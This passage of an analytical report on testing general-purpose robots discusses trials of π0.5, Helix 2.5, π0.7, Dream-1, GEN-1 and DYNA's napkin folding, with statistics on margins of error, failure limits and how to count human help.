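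The researchers took the robot to three real homes and asked it to put dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and loose items in a drawer. They scored it with partial credit, as in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. Black and colleagues report that it succeeded consistently in all three homes. They ran most of their comparisons in mock kitchens and bedrooms, which they could reset to the same state for each version of the model.

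To test whether variety in the training homes mattered, the researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version saw the same number of distinct examples, so the versions trained on more locations had more variety but not more data. Average performance on four chores generally rose with the number of locations.

Black and colleagues also trained a control version on data from the test rooms. The version trained on 104 other locations did about as well. This is stronger evidence of transfer than a success rate alone, because the control provides an estimate of how well the robot would have done in familiar rooms. Since training on data from the test rooms brought little extra benefit, most of the remaining failures probably had causes other than unfamiliarity. A version trained on data from the test rooms without the other data sources did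 significantly worse than the control, so data from those rooms was not enough by itself.

Physical Intelligence next removed the sources of training data one at a time. The company's own summary, *π0.5* (2025), gives the results of a test in which the robot had to put away objects named in the instruction. The "familiar" objects in this test were also new items, but of kinds that had appeared in training.

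| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| All sources | 83% | 94% |
| Without pictures and text from the web | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

Removing the web data made almost no difference to performance with familiar kinds of object, but lowered it by 20 points with unfamiliar ones. This is likely because the robot became worse at working out which object the instruction meant. It went for the right unfamiliar object 94% of the time with the web data and 80% without it. Removing the recordings of other robots lowered performance with both kinds of object and on the longer cleaning chores, where removing the web data made no significant difference.

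Oddly, the full model did better with unfamiliar kinds of object than with familiar ones. The unfamiliar objects may have been easier to grip, or the difference may be due to chance. In the cleaning experiments, each version had only ten trials per chore. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, notes that ten pass-or-fail trials have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points when the true success rate is near 50%. Partial credit usually narrows the margin, so the large drops in the table are probably real, but differences of a few points mean little.

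The robot still had trouble in some homes. Black and colleagues mention unfamiliar drawer handles, cabinets that it could hardly open, and spills that its own arm hid from the camera. Sometimes it opened and closed the same drawer several times when it was supposed to be putting things away.

### Figure's trial in 30 homes

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoids, ran a much larger test in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and linked to its write-up, *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*. Helix 2.5 is the model that controls the Figure 03 humanoid. Figure ran the trials and published the results itself, though its account is unusually detailed.

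The robot's three chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. Park Jeong-hwan's (박정환, 2026) *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* gives Figure's rules and counts. The last column of the table is for policies with the same design and the same training on the chores, but without the earlier training on human behaviour.

| Chore | What counted as success | Time limit | Helix 2.5 | Without pretraining |
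|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| Towels | All four folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Bed | Both pillows and both top corners of the duvet at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
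| All three | | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the combined figure without pretraining as 9%, while its chart gives 8%, which is what 35 out of 420 comes to.

Trials received no partial credit, and if a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the bedding without following a fixed arrangement. According to ifanr's (爱范儿) *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), the evaluation was also blind, which presumably means that the scorers didn't know which policy was running.

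These rules are much stricter than those for π0.5. Suppose the robot had to put away 14 toys, and its chance of success with each was independent of the others. To finish 40% of the time, it would need to succeed with about 94% of the toys, because 0.94¹⁴ is roughly 0.4. The same robot would score over 90% under a partial-credit rule. Figure's 56% is therefore not directly comparable with Physical Intelligence's percentages, and the table is not evidence that toys are harder to handle than duvets.

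Figure used "zero-shot" to mean that the homes and the objects were new. The company collected no data in the 30 homes and did not adjust the model for any of them. The robot had to use whatever sofa, bed and folding surface was there. Figure had set aside the toys, towels and bedding for the test. It used an AI model and then a human check to confirm that none of them appeared in the training data for the chores.

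Figure had already fine-tuned Helix 2.5 on each chore, with data from other places, and used a separate fixed version of the model for each. So the trial is evidence that three trained policies can each do their own chore in homes they weren't trained in, but not that one policy can do all three chores.

Helix 2.5 may also have seen the test objects during pretraining. It first learned from Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people doing everyday things, and the check on the objects covered only the data for the chores. ifanr reports that none of the three chores accounted for more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, but even a small share of Index can amount to many hours. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, or some 50,000 hours a day. If 1.9% of one day's recordings showed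 people making beds, that would be over 900 hours, although Figure filters the recordings before training.

The trial is still fair, because a household robot should be able to learn from other people's bedrooms and then work in a new one. But the result is less informative about chores that people rarely film, such as descaling a kettle.

The best part of the experiment is the comparison with policies that skipped pretraining. Figure changed only that one thing and success rose from 8% to 56%, so pretraining clearly helped. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit was specific to new homes. The policies without pretraining may never have learned to fold towels properly anywhere, even in Figure's own laboratory. Trials in the homes where Figure had collected its training data would separate the two explanations, as Physical Intelligence's control did.

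Figure compared Helix 2.5 with its previous model, Helix 02, which had trained on data from the place where it was tested. According to ifanr, Helix 2.5 worked in 30 new homes and matched Helix 02's success rate with half as much data for the chore. This suggests that new homes are no longer a large handicap, but Figure also pretrained the two models differently, so the comparison isn't as clean a test as the one for π0.5.

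GeekPark's (极客公园) *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) quotes two of Figure's rivals, who were less impressed. Tony Zhao of Sunday Robotics, which is developing its own home robot, stressed that Figure's robot fails nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoids, argued that the numbers prove that Figure's approach, learning by imitation, cannot generalise, because a system that generalises works in a new place every time.

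Ensslen's definition doesn't distinguish a robot that is unreliable everywhere from one that performs worse in unfamiliar places. If a robot folds towels successfully 56% of the time in strangers' homes, it has a transfer problem if its success rate in its own laboratory was 99%, but not if that rate was also 56%. Figure's headline number is consistent with either case, though the comparison with Helix 02 weakly suggests general unreliability.

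Figure also reports that each doubling of the Index data, over an eightfold range, made the model better at predicting the robot's next movement, by an amount the company could forecast. This is encouraging for its plans to collect more data. But the forecast was only for prediction error, and nobody yet knows how many more beds the robot would make with more data.

### Why the number of homes matters more than the number of trials

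With 237 successes in 420 trials, the usual 95% range for the success rate is 0.564 ± 1.96 × √(0.564 × 0.436 / 420), or about 52% to 61%. This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but Figure ran an average of 14 in each home. If the gap between a bed and the wall is too narrow for the robot, it will probably fail to make that bed repeatedly, and the later failures add little information. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as reasons robot trials may be correlated.

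Statisticians measure how alike trials in the same home are with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two trials in one home are no more alike than two trials in different homes, and 1 if every trial in a home has the same result. With m trials per home, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m is 14 and ρ is 0.1, the factor is 1 + 13 × 0.1 = 2.3. Figure's 420 trials then give as much information as about 420 / 2.3 = 183 independent trials, and the range widens to about 49% to 64%.

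The value of 0.1 for the correlation ρ is an assumption. It would mean that success rates in individual homes typically differ from the average by about 16 percentage points, which seems plausible for homes with different beds and floors. If ρ were 0.3, the range would be about 46% to 67%, and the improvement from 8% would still be far too large to be chance. Anyone could calculate ρ from a table of results for each home.

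Figure's executives emphasise that the robot succeeded at least once in every home, which is weaker evidence than it sounds. A robot with only a 20% chance of success per attempt in a difficult home would still have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 independent attempts.

The next table applies the same formula, with ρ at 0.1 and a success rate of 56%, to other ways of running the test.

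| Homes | Trials per home | Total trials | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 420 | ±7.2 points |
| 30 | 28 | 840 | ±6.5 points |
| 60 | 7 | 420 | ±6.0 points |
| 60 | 14 | 840 | ±5.1 points |
| 420 | 1 | 420 | ±4.7 points |

Spreading the same 420 trials over 60 homes improves the estimate more than running twice as many trials in the original 30 would. With only 30 homes, the margin would never fall below about 5.6 points, however many beds the robot made. Adding a home costs more than running another trial in an old one, because someone has to rent it and drive the robot there. A tester should therefore still run several trials in each home, but spend any extra money on adding homes.

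*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, likewise points out that for a claim about unseen objects, the number of objects matters rather than the number of trials. A robot that folds the same four towels 100 times has shown only that it can fold those four towels. When jobs follow one another without a reset, each job starts from the state the last one left behind, so *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory work, recommends either counting the whole run as one observation or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

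Comparing two robots takes even more trials than measuring one. *Physical AI* calculates that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials of each policy (at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference). With 14 trials per home and a correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same home, each policy needs roughly 820 trials, or nearly 60 homes. A tester can reduce the number by sending both robots to the same homes, so that a difficult room lowers both scores. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a version of this design in which the tester tries every policy once in each place before moving to the next.

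None of these margins accounts for a biased choice of homes. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a policy's performance as its average over a distribution of environments, so a success rate means little until the tester has specified that distribution. Figure's 56% is an estimate for homes like the ones it rented. GeekPark's reporter thought the homes in the video still looked like 30 well-lit showrooms, and ifanr noted that rented homes may lack the Lego on the carpet and the charging cables between the sofa cushions. To estimate how the robot would do for ordinary buyers, a tester could choose customers at random from a list of orders, run the test in their homes, and ask them not to tidy up first.

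## Whether the standard should cover different robot bodies

The tests described so far change the task or the home but keep the same robot. A standard could make three different demands about robot bodies.

| Demand | What has to happen | Who would want it |
|---|---|---|
| One robot, many jobs | A single robot does all the jobs with the body it was sold with | A household or a small workshop |
| Retraining | One model runs many kinds of robot, after further training on data from each | A developer with several robots |
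| Zero-shot control | One model runs a kind of robot that was absent from its training data, with no further training | A developer with a new robot and no data |

Zero-shot control would be especially useful to a company launching a new robot. According to *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), the launch post of Dream Labs, a start-up that sells robot control, people won't buy a robot until it is useful, but making it useful takes data that don't exist until people use it.

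### A new job for a familiar arm: π0.7

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, is a robot foundation model that runs several kinds of robot. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model with about 5 billion parameters. Most of them belong to a vision-language model built on Google's open Gemma 3, which processes the camera images and the prompt. A smaller "action expert" of 860 million parameters then produces the next 50 movement commands. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newer set. The model also receives up to six past frames from each camera, taken a second apart, which helps with jobs such as putting exactly two scoops of beans into a coffee grinder.

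Two other models help write the prompt. A high-level policy breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". An image generator, which the company calls a world model, then draws what the robot's cameras should see once the step is done. The pictures show details that the words leave out, such as how the gripper should hold the fridge handle. The generator draws new pictures when the step changes, or after four seconds if it hasn't.

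The rest of the prompt describes how well to do the job. A prompt for peeling vegetables might specify a speed of 8,000, a quality of 5 out of 5 and no mistakes. The "speed" is a duration in time steps, so 8,000 means 160 seconds on a robot that takes 50 steps a second. In training, these labels describe how each recording went, including slow and failed ones. In use, the engineers always request top quality, no mistakes and a fast time, so the model can learn from bad recordings without imitating them. When Ai and colleagues added lower-quality laundry recordings to the training data, versions with the labels kept improving, while versions without them could get worse.

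The company tested whether a skill could move between robots by having π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. It had recorded laundry folding mostly on a small, light two-armed robot and never on the UR5e arms. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, and they stand at the sides of the table. Each shirt started flat. The robot earned one point for each of three folds and up to three for neatness, and only a score of six counted as a success.

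For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators tried the same task. They averaged 375 hours' practice on various robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. Each had three attempts and no warm-up. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and earned 90.9% of the points on average. Using generated pictures, π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time and earned 85.6% of the points.

The operators' success rate doesn't match a whole number of successes in 30 trials, because 24 would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. Thirty trials also leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the test can't establish that the model and the operators are equally good. It is better evidence that π0.7 is not far behind a skilled person's first attempts. The operators would probably have improved with an afternoon's practice.

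π0.7 also changed its technique to suit the arms. Operators of the small robot often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the UR5e the model gripped the cloth from straight above. So it was not just replaying movements from the other robot.

But π0.7's training data included some from the UR5e arms. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's own summary, describes the pair as one of the least represented robots in that data. Only the combination of that robot with laundry was new. The test therefore doesn't show zero-shot control of an unfamiliar robot, but this kind of transfer would still save a developer a lot of work. Recording 50 jobs on each of five robots takes 250 sets of recordings. If every skill carried over between robots, the developer would need only 50, one for each job.

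Skills carried over less easily when the robots differed more. After training on several robots, Physical Intelligence's earlier models set a table well on another robot that had no recordings of the job. But they did much worse than π0.7 at putting shirts in a bag with a single UR5e arm after training on a small two-armed robot. All the robots in these tests had simple two-jawed grippers, so the results don't show whether skills would carry over to hands with fingers.

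### New jobs, with and without coaching

Physical Intelligence also gave π0.7 jobs that the company had not deliberately recorded on any robot. When told only to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The company then trained the high-level policy on the coaching instructions so that it could guide the robot without a person. Ai and colleagues report that on five new jobs, robots guided by this policy performed roughly as well as they had with live coaching.

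Talking would be a convenient way for an owner to teach a robot, since it takes less skill and equipment than teleoperation. Still, the robot needed coaching before it could do the job alone, and the scored task was fairly short. The robot had to open the air fryer, pick up the potato, put it in and close the air fryer again, and the score did not cover the cooking.

It is also unclear how new the job was. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some from a public dataset, and called them quite different from the test. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the public data, a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The test was nearly the same job, with a potato instead of a bottle.

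Ai and colleagues concede that they can't always tell whether a task is new when the dataset is this large. They argue that this makes little practical difference, because a model that can recombine old skills saves the user from collecting data. That is true for the owner of an air fryer, but someone evaluating the robot to predict how it will handle an unusual appliance needs to know whether the training data contained a close match.

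At making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, which were all in its training data, π0.7 roughly matched the success rates of specialist models that Physical Intelligence had tuned for one job each. It was faster than the specialists at building boxes and folding varied laundry. But π0.7 had trained on recordings of these specialists at work, and it did significantly worse without recordings from the company's earlier trials. So the company still relied on specialists while building the general model.

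The success rate is also lower for unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues report 60–80% for these, and often above 90% for familiar tasks. All the figures for π0.7 come from its maker.

### How much data a new body needs

Retraining a model for a new robot is a weaker requirement than zero-shot control, and it is more impressive when it takes less data. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) introduces DreamZero, a model that predicts both the robot's next movements and a video of the result. DreamZero adapted to a new robot with 30 minutes of "play" data from that robot and could still do tasks it had not seen.

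Generalist's *GEN-1*, an April 2026 announcement from another developer, reports using about an hour of robot data for each result. GEN-1 first trained on half a million hours of recordings from people wearing low-cost devices, with no robot data, so it had to learn both the robot and the job from that hour. It then succeeded 99% of the time at folding boxes, packing phones and servicing robot vacuums. The previous model averaged 64% on these three jobs, and a model without the earlier training averaged 19%. Generalist says that some jobs it has tried fall short of 99%, and that some jobs need a higher rate.

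Generalist's hour of data covers one job on one robot, while DreamZero's half hour covers the robot as a whole. At these rates, 50 jobs on five robots would take 250 hours of data with Generalist's approach and two and a half hours with DreamZero's. But Generalist's hour produced near-perfect reliability on a simple job, whereas DreamZero's half hour made it possible to attempt many jobs. A standard should therefore state both how much data is allowed and whether that allowance covers one job or all of them.

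A new hand can be as big a change as a new arm. Generalist's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands*, published in July 2026, describes fine-tuning the GEN-1 model for tools such as tongs, a whisk and a power screwdriver, each attached in place of the gripper. Fine-tuning changed the model's parameters by 2.5% to 11.4% relative to their original size, and the screwdriver required a larger change than the tongs. This is a clever measure of how unfamiliar a tool is to the model, but it doesn't show how well the model uses the tool after fine-tuning.

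Generalist also filmed an engineer swapping the robot's hand in the middle of a job. The same model kept running, and the robot finished the job in a different way. That is closer to what an owner would want from a robot that changes its own tools. The company does not give success rates for the swap or the new tools, and nobody else has reported testing them.

A robot that picks up a new tool still has the same body. 华尔街见闻's account of GEN-1.5, the next model, describes a robot that had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush and then did it with a banana, although nobody had taught it to (华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*). The banana was a new object, but the robot's hand stayed the same.

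### Robots the model has never controlled

In October 2026 Dream Labs, whose founders had worked on DreamZero, released Dream-1, which the company advertises as able to control robots it was not trained on. The customer connects a two-armed robot with two-jawed grippers, sends camera images and an instruction over the internet, and gets movements back. Dream Labs says this takes no fine-tuning or demonstrations from that robot. It shows clips of 27 such robots in simulation and some real ones, including the PR2, a research robot from 18 years ago.

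Dream-1 can work with so many arms partly because it leaves some of the control to them. 吕 (2026), in *机器人行业“鸡生蛋”难题，被前英伟达团队撕开一道口子*, explains that it outputs where each gripper should go and whether the gripper should open or close, while the robot's own software works out how to bend the joints. As a result, Dream-1 may fail if an obstacle blocks the elbow or the arm can't bend far enough. It also doesn't control walking, moving bases or hands with fingers, so "robots it has never seen" currently means stationary robots of one broad type.

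The clips show that Dream-1 can sometimes run an unfamiliar robot, but the company chose which simulated runs to show. According to 吕, Dream-1 averaged 59% per task in the company's own evaluation. *Robot Brains For 75 Cents/Hour?* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a success rate of 80% for simple picking and placing. For customers who need more precision, Dream Labs sells a fine-tuning service that uses demonstrations from the customer's robot, so the model still has to be retrained for them.

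Robocurve was one of the sites that tried Dream-1. Y Combinator's *Robocurve* describes the company as a public benefit corporation that evaluates AI and robots on real-world tasks. The maker's launch post includes a clip from Robocurve, but the clip is not an independent evaluation.

General language models are a more surprising example, because their makers did not design them mainly to control robots. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) recounts that an OpenAI employee gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra succeeded in 22.48% of attempts across 42 simulated tasks without fine-tuning for them, compared with 19.34% for the best of the trained robot policies compared and 6.91%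 for π0.5. By late November, language models held the top two places in a ranking that combines several robot benchmarks, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026).

Astra, like Dream-1, specifies where the gripper should go. It then uses new camera images to correct its mistakes. This works for an unfamiliar arm but is too slow for balancing on two legs. When Anthropic tried chat models on several robot bodies, the models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy to handle the movements, although on a good run a model could slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze.

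Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a test that suits this kind of model. Each language model controls a simulated humanoid and gets five practice runs per task. It may keep only the notes and code it wrote, and is then scored on ten new scenes. The model can learn about the robot much as a person would, without being retrained.

### Humanoids and purpose-built robots

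A human shape is an advantage for a robot meant to do all of a household's chores, because homes and the tools in them are designed for people. A humanoid can in principle climb the stairs, reach the door handles and use scissors that need a thumb, without any changes to the house.

A human shape may also make it easier for a robot to learn from recordings of people, since it can copy their movements more directly. This advantage matters less if models can translate between bodies, and recent models suggest they can. GEN-1 learned from people and then controlled grippers, and π0.7 held a shirt in a new way when controlling a different pair of arms.

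For most individual jobs, some other shape is better than a humanoid one. A dishwasher needs no hands, a robot vacuum fits under the sofa, and a wheeled robot doesn't have to balance. Rivière and Denain note that purpose-built systems already work well for the simpler jobs that robots do commercially. Generalist makes a similar argument about hands. It expects robots to switch between many tools and thinks that limiting them to five fingers would be "a failure of imagination". Generalist sells a model for many kinds of robot, so it has a commercial interest in this view, just as humanoid makers do in theirs.

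The two sides are partly answering different questions. A purpose-built machine is worth buying when one job takes many hours, as unloading boxes does in a warehouse. In the invented household with 20 hours of chores a week, a separate machine for cleaning floors might be worth having, but one for the 18 minutes of watering plants would not. A single versatile robot makes most sense for the many small jobs that don't justify their own machine.

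A versatile robot may not need legs. In a flat, a robot with two arms on a wheeled base can do much of the work a legged one can, and the robot in the π0.5 trials had that shape. A standard should therefore specify the jobs and places and let manufacturers choose the body. Requiring a humanoid would exclude other robots that do the work well, and might admit a humanoid that can do little besides walk.

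### Failing a robot for its hardware

A wheeled robot that can't climb stairs will fail every job on the upper floor, however good its software is. Suppose that in the invented household, all the beds, half the cleaning and half the tidying are upstairs. Those chores take 0.6 + 2 + 1 = 3.6 hours a week, so a robot that stays on the ground floor could do at most 82% of the chore hours. The same robot could reach all the chores in a single-storey home.

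If the test is of one robot for many jobs, it is fair to count failures caused by the robot's body, such as being unable to climb steps, because the job is left undone whether the body or the software is at fault. The manufacturer can avoid these failures by stating before the test that the robot is for homes without steps, and the tester would then sample only those homes. But the result should state the same restriction, and the manufacturer shouldn't be able to add it after watching the robot fail.

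If the test is meant to evaluate the control model, it would be unfair to include tasks that the robot's body cannot do. For example, no model can make an ordinary wheeled base climb a staircase. With such tasks included, the score would depend mostly on which robot the tester chose.

Many cases are less clear than stairs, but a tester can often tell hardware failures from software failures by having a skilled person teleoperate the same robot. If the person can do the job and the model can't, the hardware is good enough and the problem is the model. If the person also fails, the cause may be the hardware or the remote control. Generalist notes that teleoperators work with delays and a poor view and can't feel what they are touching.

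The UR5e trial was a test of this kind. Since experienced operators failed about as often as π0.7 did, the awkward arms probably caused many of the model's failures. But the operators had no chance to practise, so some of those failures may still have been avoidable.

### A rule for each demand

To test whether one robot can do many jobs, the judge could require the manufacturer to submit a single model of robot, with the body, tools and software that customers get. The robot attempts randomly chosen jobs in randomly chosen homes, all within the stated range. It may change its own tools, but if a person has to change them, that counts as help. Every failure counts, whatever the cause, but the judge records whether a teleoperator could have done the job so that the manufacturer knows what to fix.

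To test retraining, the developer freezes the base model before the judge picks the robots. The judge might choose five robots with different arms, grippers and cameras, and allow one hour of data from each, shared across all the jobs. The developer has to use the same training procedure for every robot. Jobs that a practised teleoperator can't do with a particular robot don't count for that robot. The judge publishes a separate score for each robot, because an average could hide one that the model can barely move.

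For zero-shot control, the developer may see a description of the robot, including its dimensions and camera positions, but may not train on any data from it. The judge checks that neither the robot nor a close copy with the same arms and grippers was in the training data. The test again counts only jobs that a teleoperator can do. The model also does the same jobs on a robot it was trained on, so that the judge can measure how much worse it performs on the unfamiliar one. As with homes, testing more robots is better than running more trials on the same few. If a model passes on two-armed robots with simple grippers, the certificate should state that the pass applies to that type of robot.

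## Setting limits for failure, speed and human help

Suppose a standard lets a household robot fail at 5% of its chores. A robot that does five chores a day could then fail about 91 times a year (5 × 365 × 0.05). An owner could probably live with that if every failure were a dropped sock, but not if one of them were a fire, and the 5% limit doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### Working back from the consequences

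One way to set a limit for each kind of failure is to estimate how many times a year an owner would tolerate it, then divide by the 1,825 chores the robot does in a year. The tolerances in this table are illustrative, but the method works with any figures.

| Failure | How often an owner might accept it | Limit per chore |
|---|---|---|
| A sock left on the floor | Once a week | 1 in 35 |
| A broken mug | Twice a year | 1 in 900 |
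| A leak that ruins the floor | Once in 20 years | 1 in 36,500 |
| A fire | Once in 10,000 years | 1 in 18 million |

The limit for fires is about 500,000 times stricter than the limit for socks, so one average failure rate can't cover both. For example, one robot might fail at 5% of its chores, but only by dropping laundry. Another might fail at 2%, but start a fire in one of every hundred failures. The second robot has the better average, but it would set the house on fire about every 2.7 years.

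If a company sold 100,000 robots that only just met the limit of one fire per robot in 10,000 years, they would start about ten fires a year, so the limit is not as cautious as it may sound.

Owners may be fairly tolerant of minor failures. Epoch AI thinks a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large market at around $20,000. At five chores a day, 90% reliability means about 180 failures a year, which is bearable if most are badly folded shirts. The same failure rate would be unacceptable in cooking, where timing makes many errors impossible to undo and the worst ones are dangerous.

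A standard should also set a stricter limit for failures that the robot reports as successes, because the owner won't know to fix them. If the robot reports that it can't close the freezer, the owner can close it in a minute, but if it reports the job as finished, the food can spoil before anyone notices.

### Long tasks and repaired mistakes

Many chores consist of dozens of steps, and a small chance of failure at each one adds up. For example, a film shows a Figure humanoid emptying and reloading a dishwasher under the control of Helix 02, the model that preceded Helix 2.5. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* counts 61 actions in four minutes, with no resets and no human intervention. The robot walked across a full-sized kitchen with the dishes, closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot.

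If each of 61 steps succeeds 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the job, the robot will finish 0.99⁶¹ of its attempts, or about 54%. To finish 95% of them, it would need to succeed at each step 0.95^(1/61) of the time, or about 99.92%, which allows one mistake in roughly 1,200 steps.

Robots can correct some of their mistakes. Let p be the chance that a step succeeds on the first try, and r the share of mistakes that the robot notices and corrects. The chance that a step ends successfully is then p + (1 − p)r, and the chance that a 61-step job succeeds is that number raised to the power of 61. The formula assumes that the steps are independent, which is only roughly true, since a badly stacked bowl can get in the way of the next one.

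| First-try success per step | No mistakes repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4% | 21% | 74% |
| 99% | 54% | 74% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

A robot that slips on 5% of steps but repairs 90% of its slips finishes a task more often than one that slips on 1% of steps and repairs none. So developers can gain as much from teaching a robot to recover as from making it more precise. But a robot can't repair every slip. Dishwasher racks leave only about a centimetre of room for error, according to Figure's *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*. A robot can lift out a plate that missed its slot and try again, but it can't repair one it has smashed. Repairs also take time, so a time limit restricts how many the robot can make.

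Figure mentions "implicit error recovery" in the 61-action run, which presumably means that the policy corrected slips as it went, without a separate recovery routine. But the company doesn't give a success rate, as The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out, so outsiders can't tell which cell of the table the robot belongs in.

The film is weak evidence on this point. If it shows the only attempt, viewers can be 95% confident that the robot finishes at least 5% of the time, because a worse robot would have had less than a 5% chance of producing it. If Figure chose the film from several attempts, it is weaker evidence still. A robot in the worst cell, with a 4% success rate, would need about 23 attempts on average to get one good take. At four minutes each, plus the time to put the dishes back, those attempts would take a day to film.

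Epoch AI adds that Figure's dishwasher robot handles glasses, bowls and plates but not small cutlery, and that the company has not shown it working in a new kitchen. The run is good evidence that a humanoid can walk, balance and handle dishes continuously for four minutes, but a buyer would also need to know how often it succeeds.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a robot's true failure rate is f, its chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit, a tester needs enough failure-free trials that a robot failing at that limit would have less than a 5% chance of completing them all. For a limit of 5%, 59 trials are enough, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. The number of trials needed is approximately 3 divided by the limit.

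| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

The tester has to set the number of trials beforehand. Otherwise a developer could keep testing until the robot happened to succeed 59 times in a row. Trials in the same home also provide less evidence than independent ones.

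Even a good robot can easily fail a short test. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% is well within a 5% limit, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure. A manufacturer that is confident in its robot should prefer a longer test that allows a few failures.

Testing of this kind is impractical for rare disasters. Showing that a robot starts fewer than one fire in 18 million chores would take about 55 million chores without a fire, or five chores a day in 30,000 homes for a year. The manufacturer has to reduce such risks by design, for example by keeping the robot away from hot things. 1X has done this with its household humanoid, NEO. Its chief executive says NEO can't pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. This makes NEO safer, but also less general because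 it rules out most cooking.

### A day of folding napkins

DYNA Robotics, a Californian start-up, has published one of the longest uninterrupted robot trials. *A Robot Learns How to Fold Napkins* (Pierce, 2025) describes how a pair of robot arms took a cloth napkin from a stack, folded it four times and put it in a bin, repeating this more than 850 times in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate. At the launch, SiliconANGLE (2025) gave the count as more than 700 and called the run an internal test.

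A success rate of 99.4% over 850 napkins means about five failures. If the napkins were independent trials, DYNA could claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below about 1.2%. To claim a rate below 1%, it would have needed three failures or fewer.

More importantly, nobody had to help DYNA's robot, which failed about five times and carried on each time. DYNA says that many robot models run into errors a few hours into a shift and then need a person to fix them. Robotics & Automation News (2025) likewise describes models that often get into states they can't recover from. Napkins can easily cause such problems because several may come off the stack at once, and the robot then has to separate them.

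But one day without help is a small sample. A robot that needed help at random moments, once every eight hours on average, would still have a 5% chance of getting through 24 hours without any. So the run supports a claim that the robot needs help less than once per eight-hour shift on average, but not that it can go a week without help.

DYNA has stronger evidence from paying customers. Epoch AI reports that DYNA's robot at Monster Laundry folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99% of the towels met the quality standard. heise online describes DYNA robots working up to 16 hours a day in hotels and laundries. A laundry owner should find this persuasive, even though about 2,000 towels would need refolding.

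These results are little evidence of breadth, because all 850 napkins were trials of one job. DYNA has also shown its robot folding shirts, and folding in a lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall, so its range is a little wider than the napkin run suggests, but it still only folds. Showing a failure rate below 5% on each of 50 different chores would take at least 59 × 50 = 2,950 trials.

Running a few trials of each chore and averaging the results takes much less work, but the average can be high even if the robot can't do one of the chores at all. A robot that never takes out the rubbish but does the other 49 chores perfectly fails only 2% of the time. The tester should publish the average and also name every chore the robot kept failing.

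### Counting human help

A robot's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether and how people helped it. The NESS (2025), a sceptics' blog, advises viewers of any demonstration to ask whether the robot is autonomous, pre-programmed or teleoperated. A standard needs finer distinctions, because people help robots in several ways, some of which are easy to overlook.

| Kind of help | Example | How to count it |
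|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A person steers the arms to load the dishwasher | The robot did not do the job itself; record the operator's time |
| Spoken coaching | "Now pull the handle towards you" | Help, if it explains how to do the job |
| Reset | Someone puts a dropped towel back within reach | Help, if the robot hasn't finished the job |
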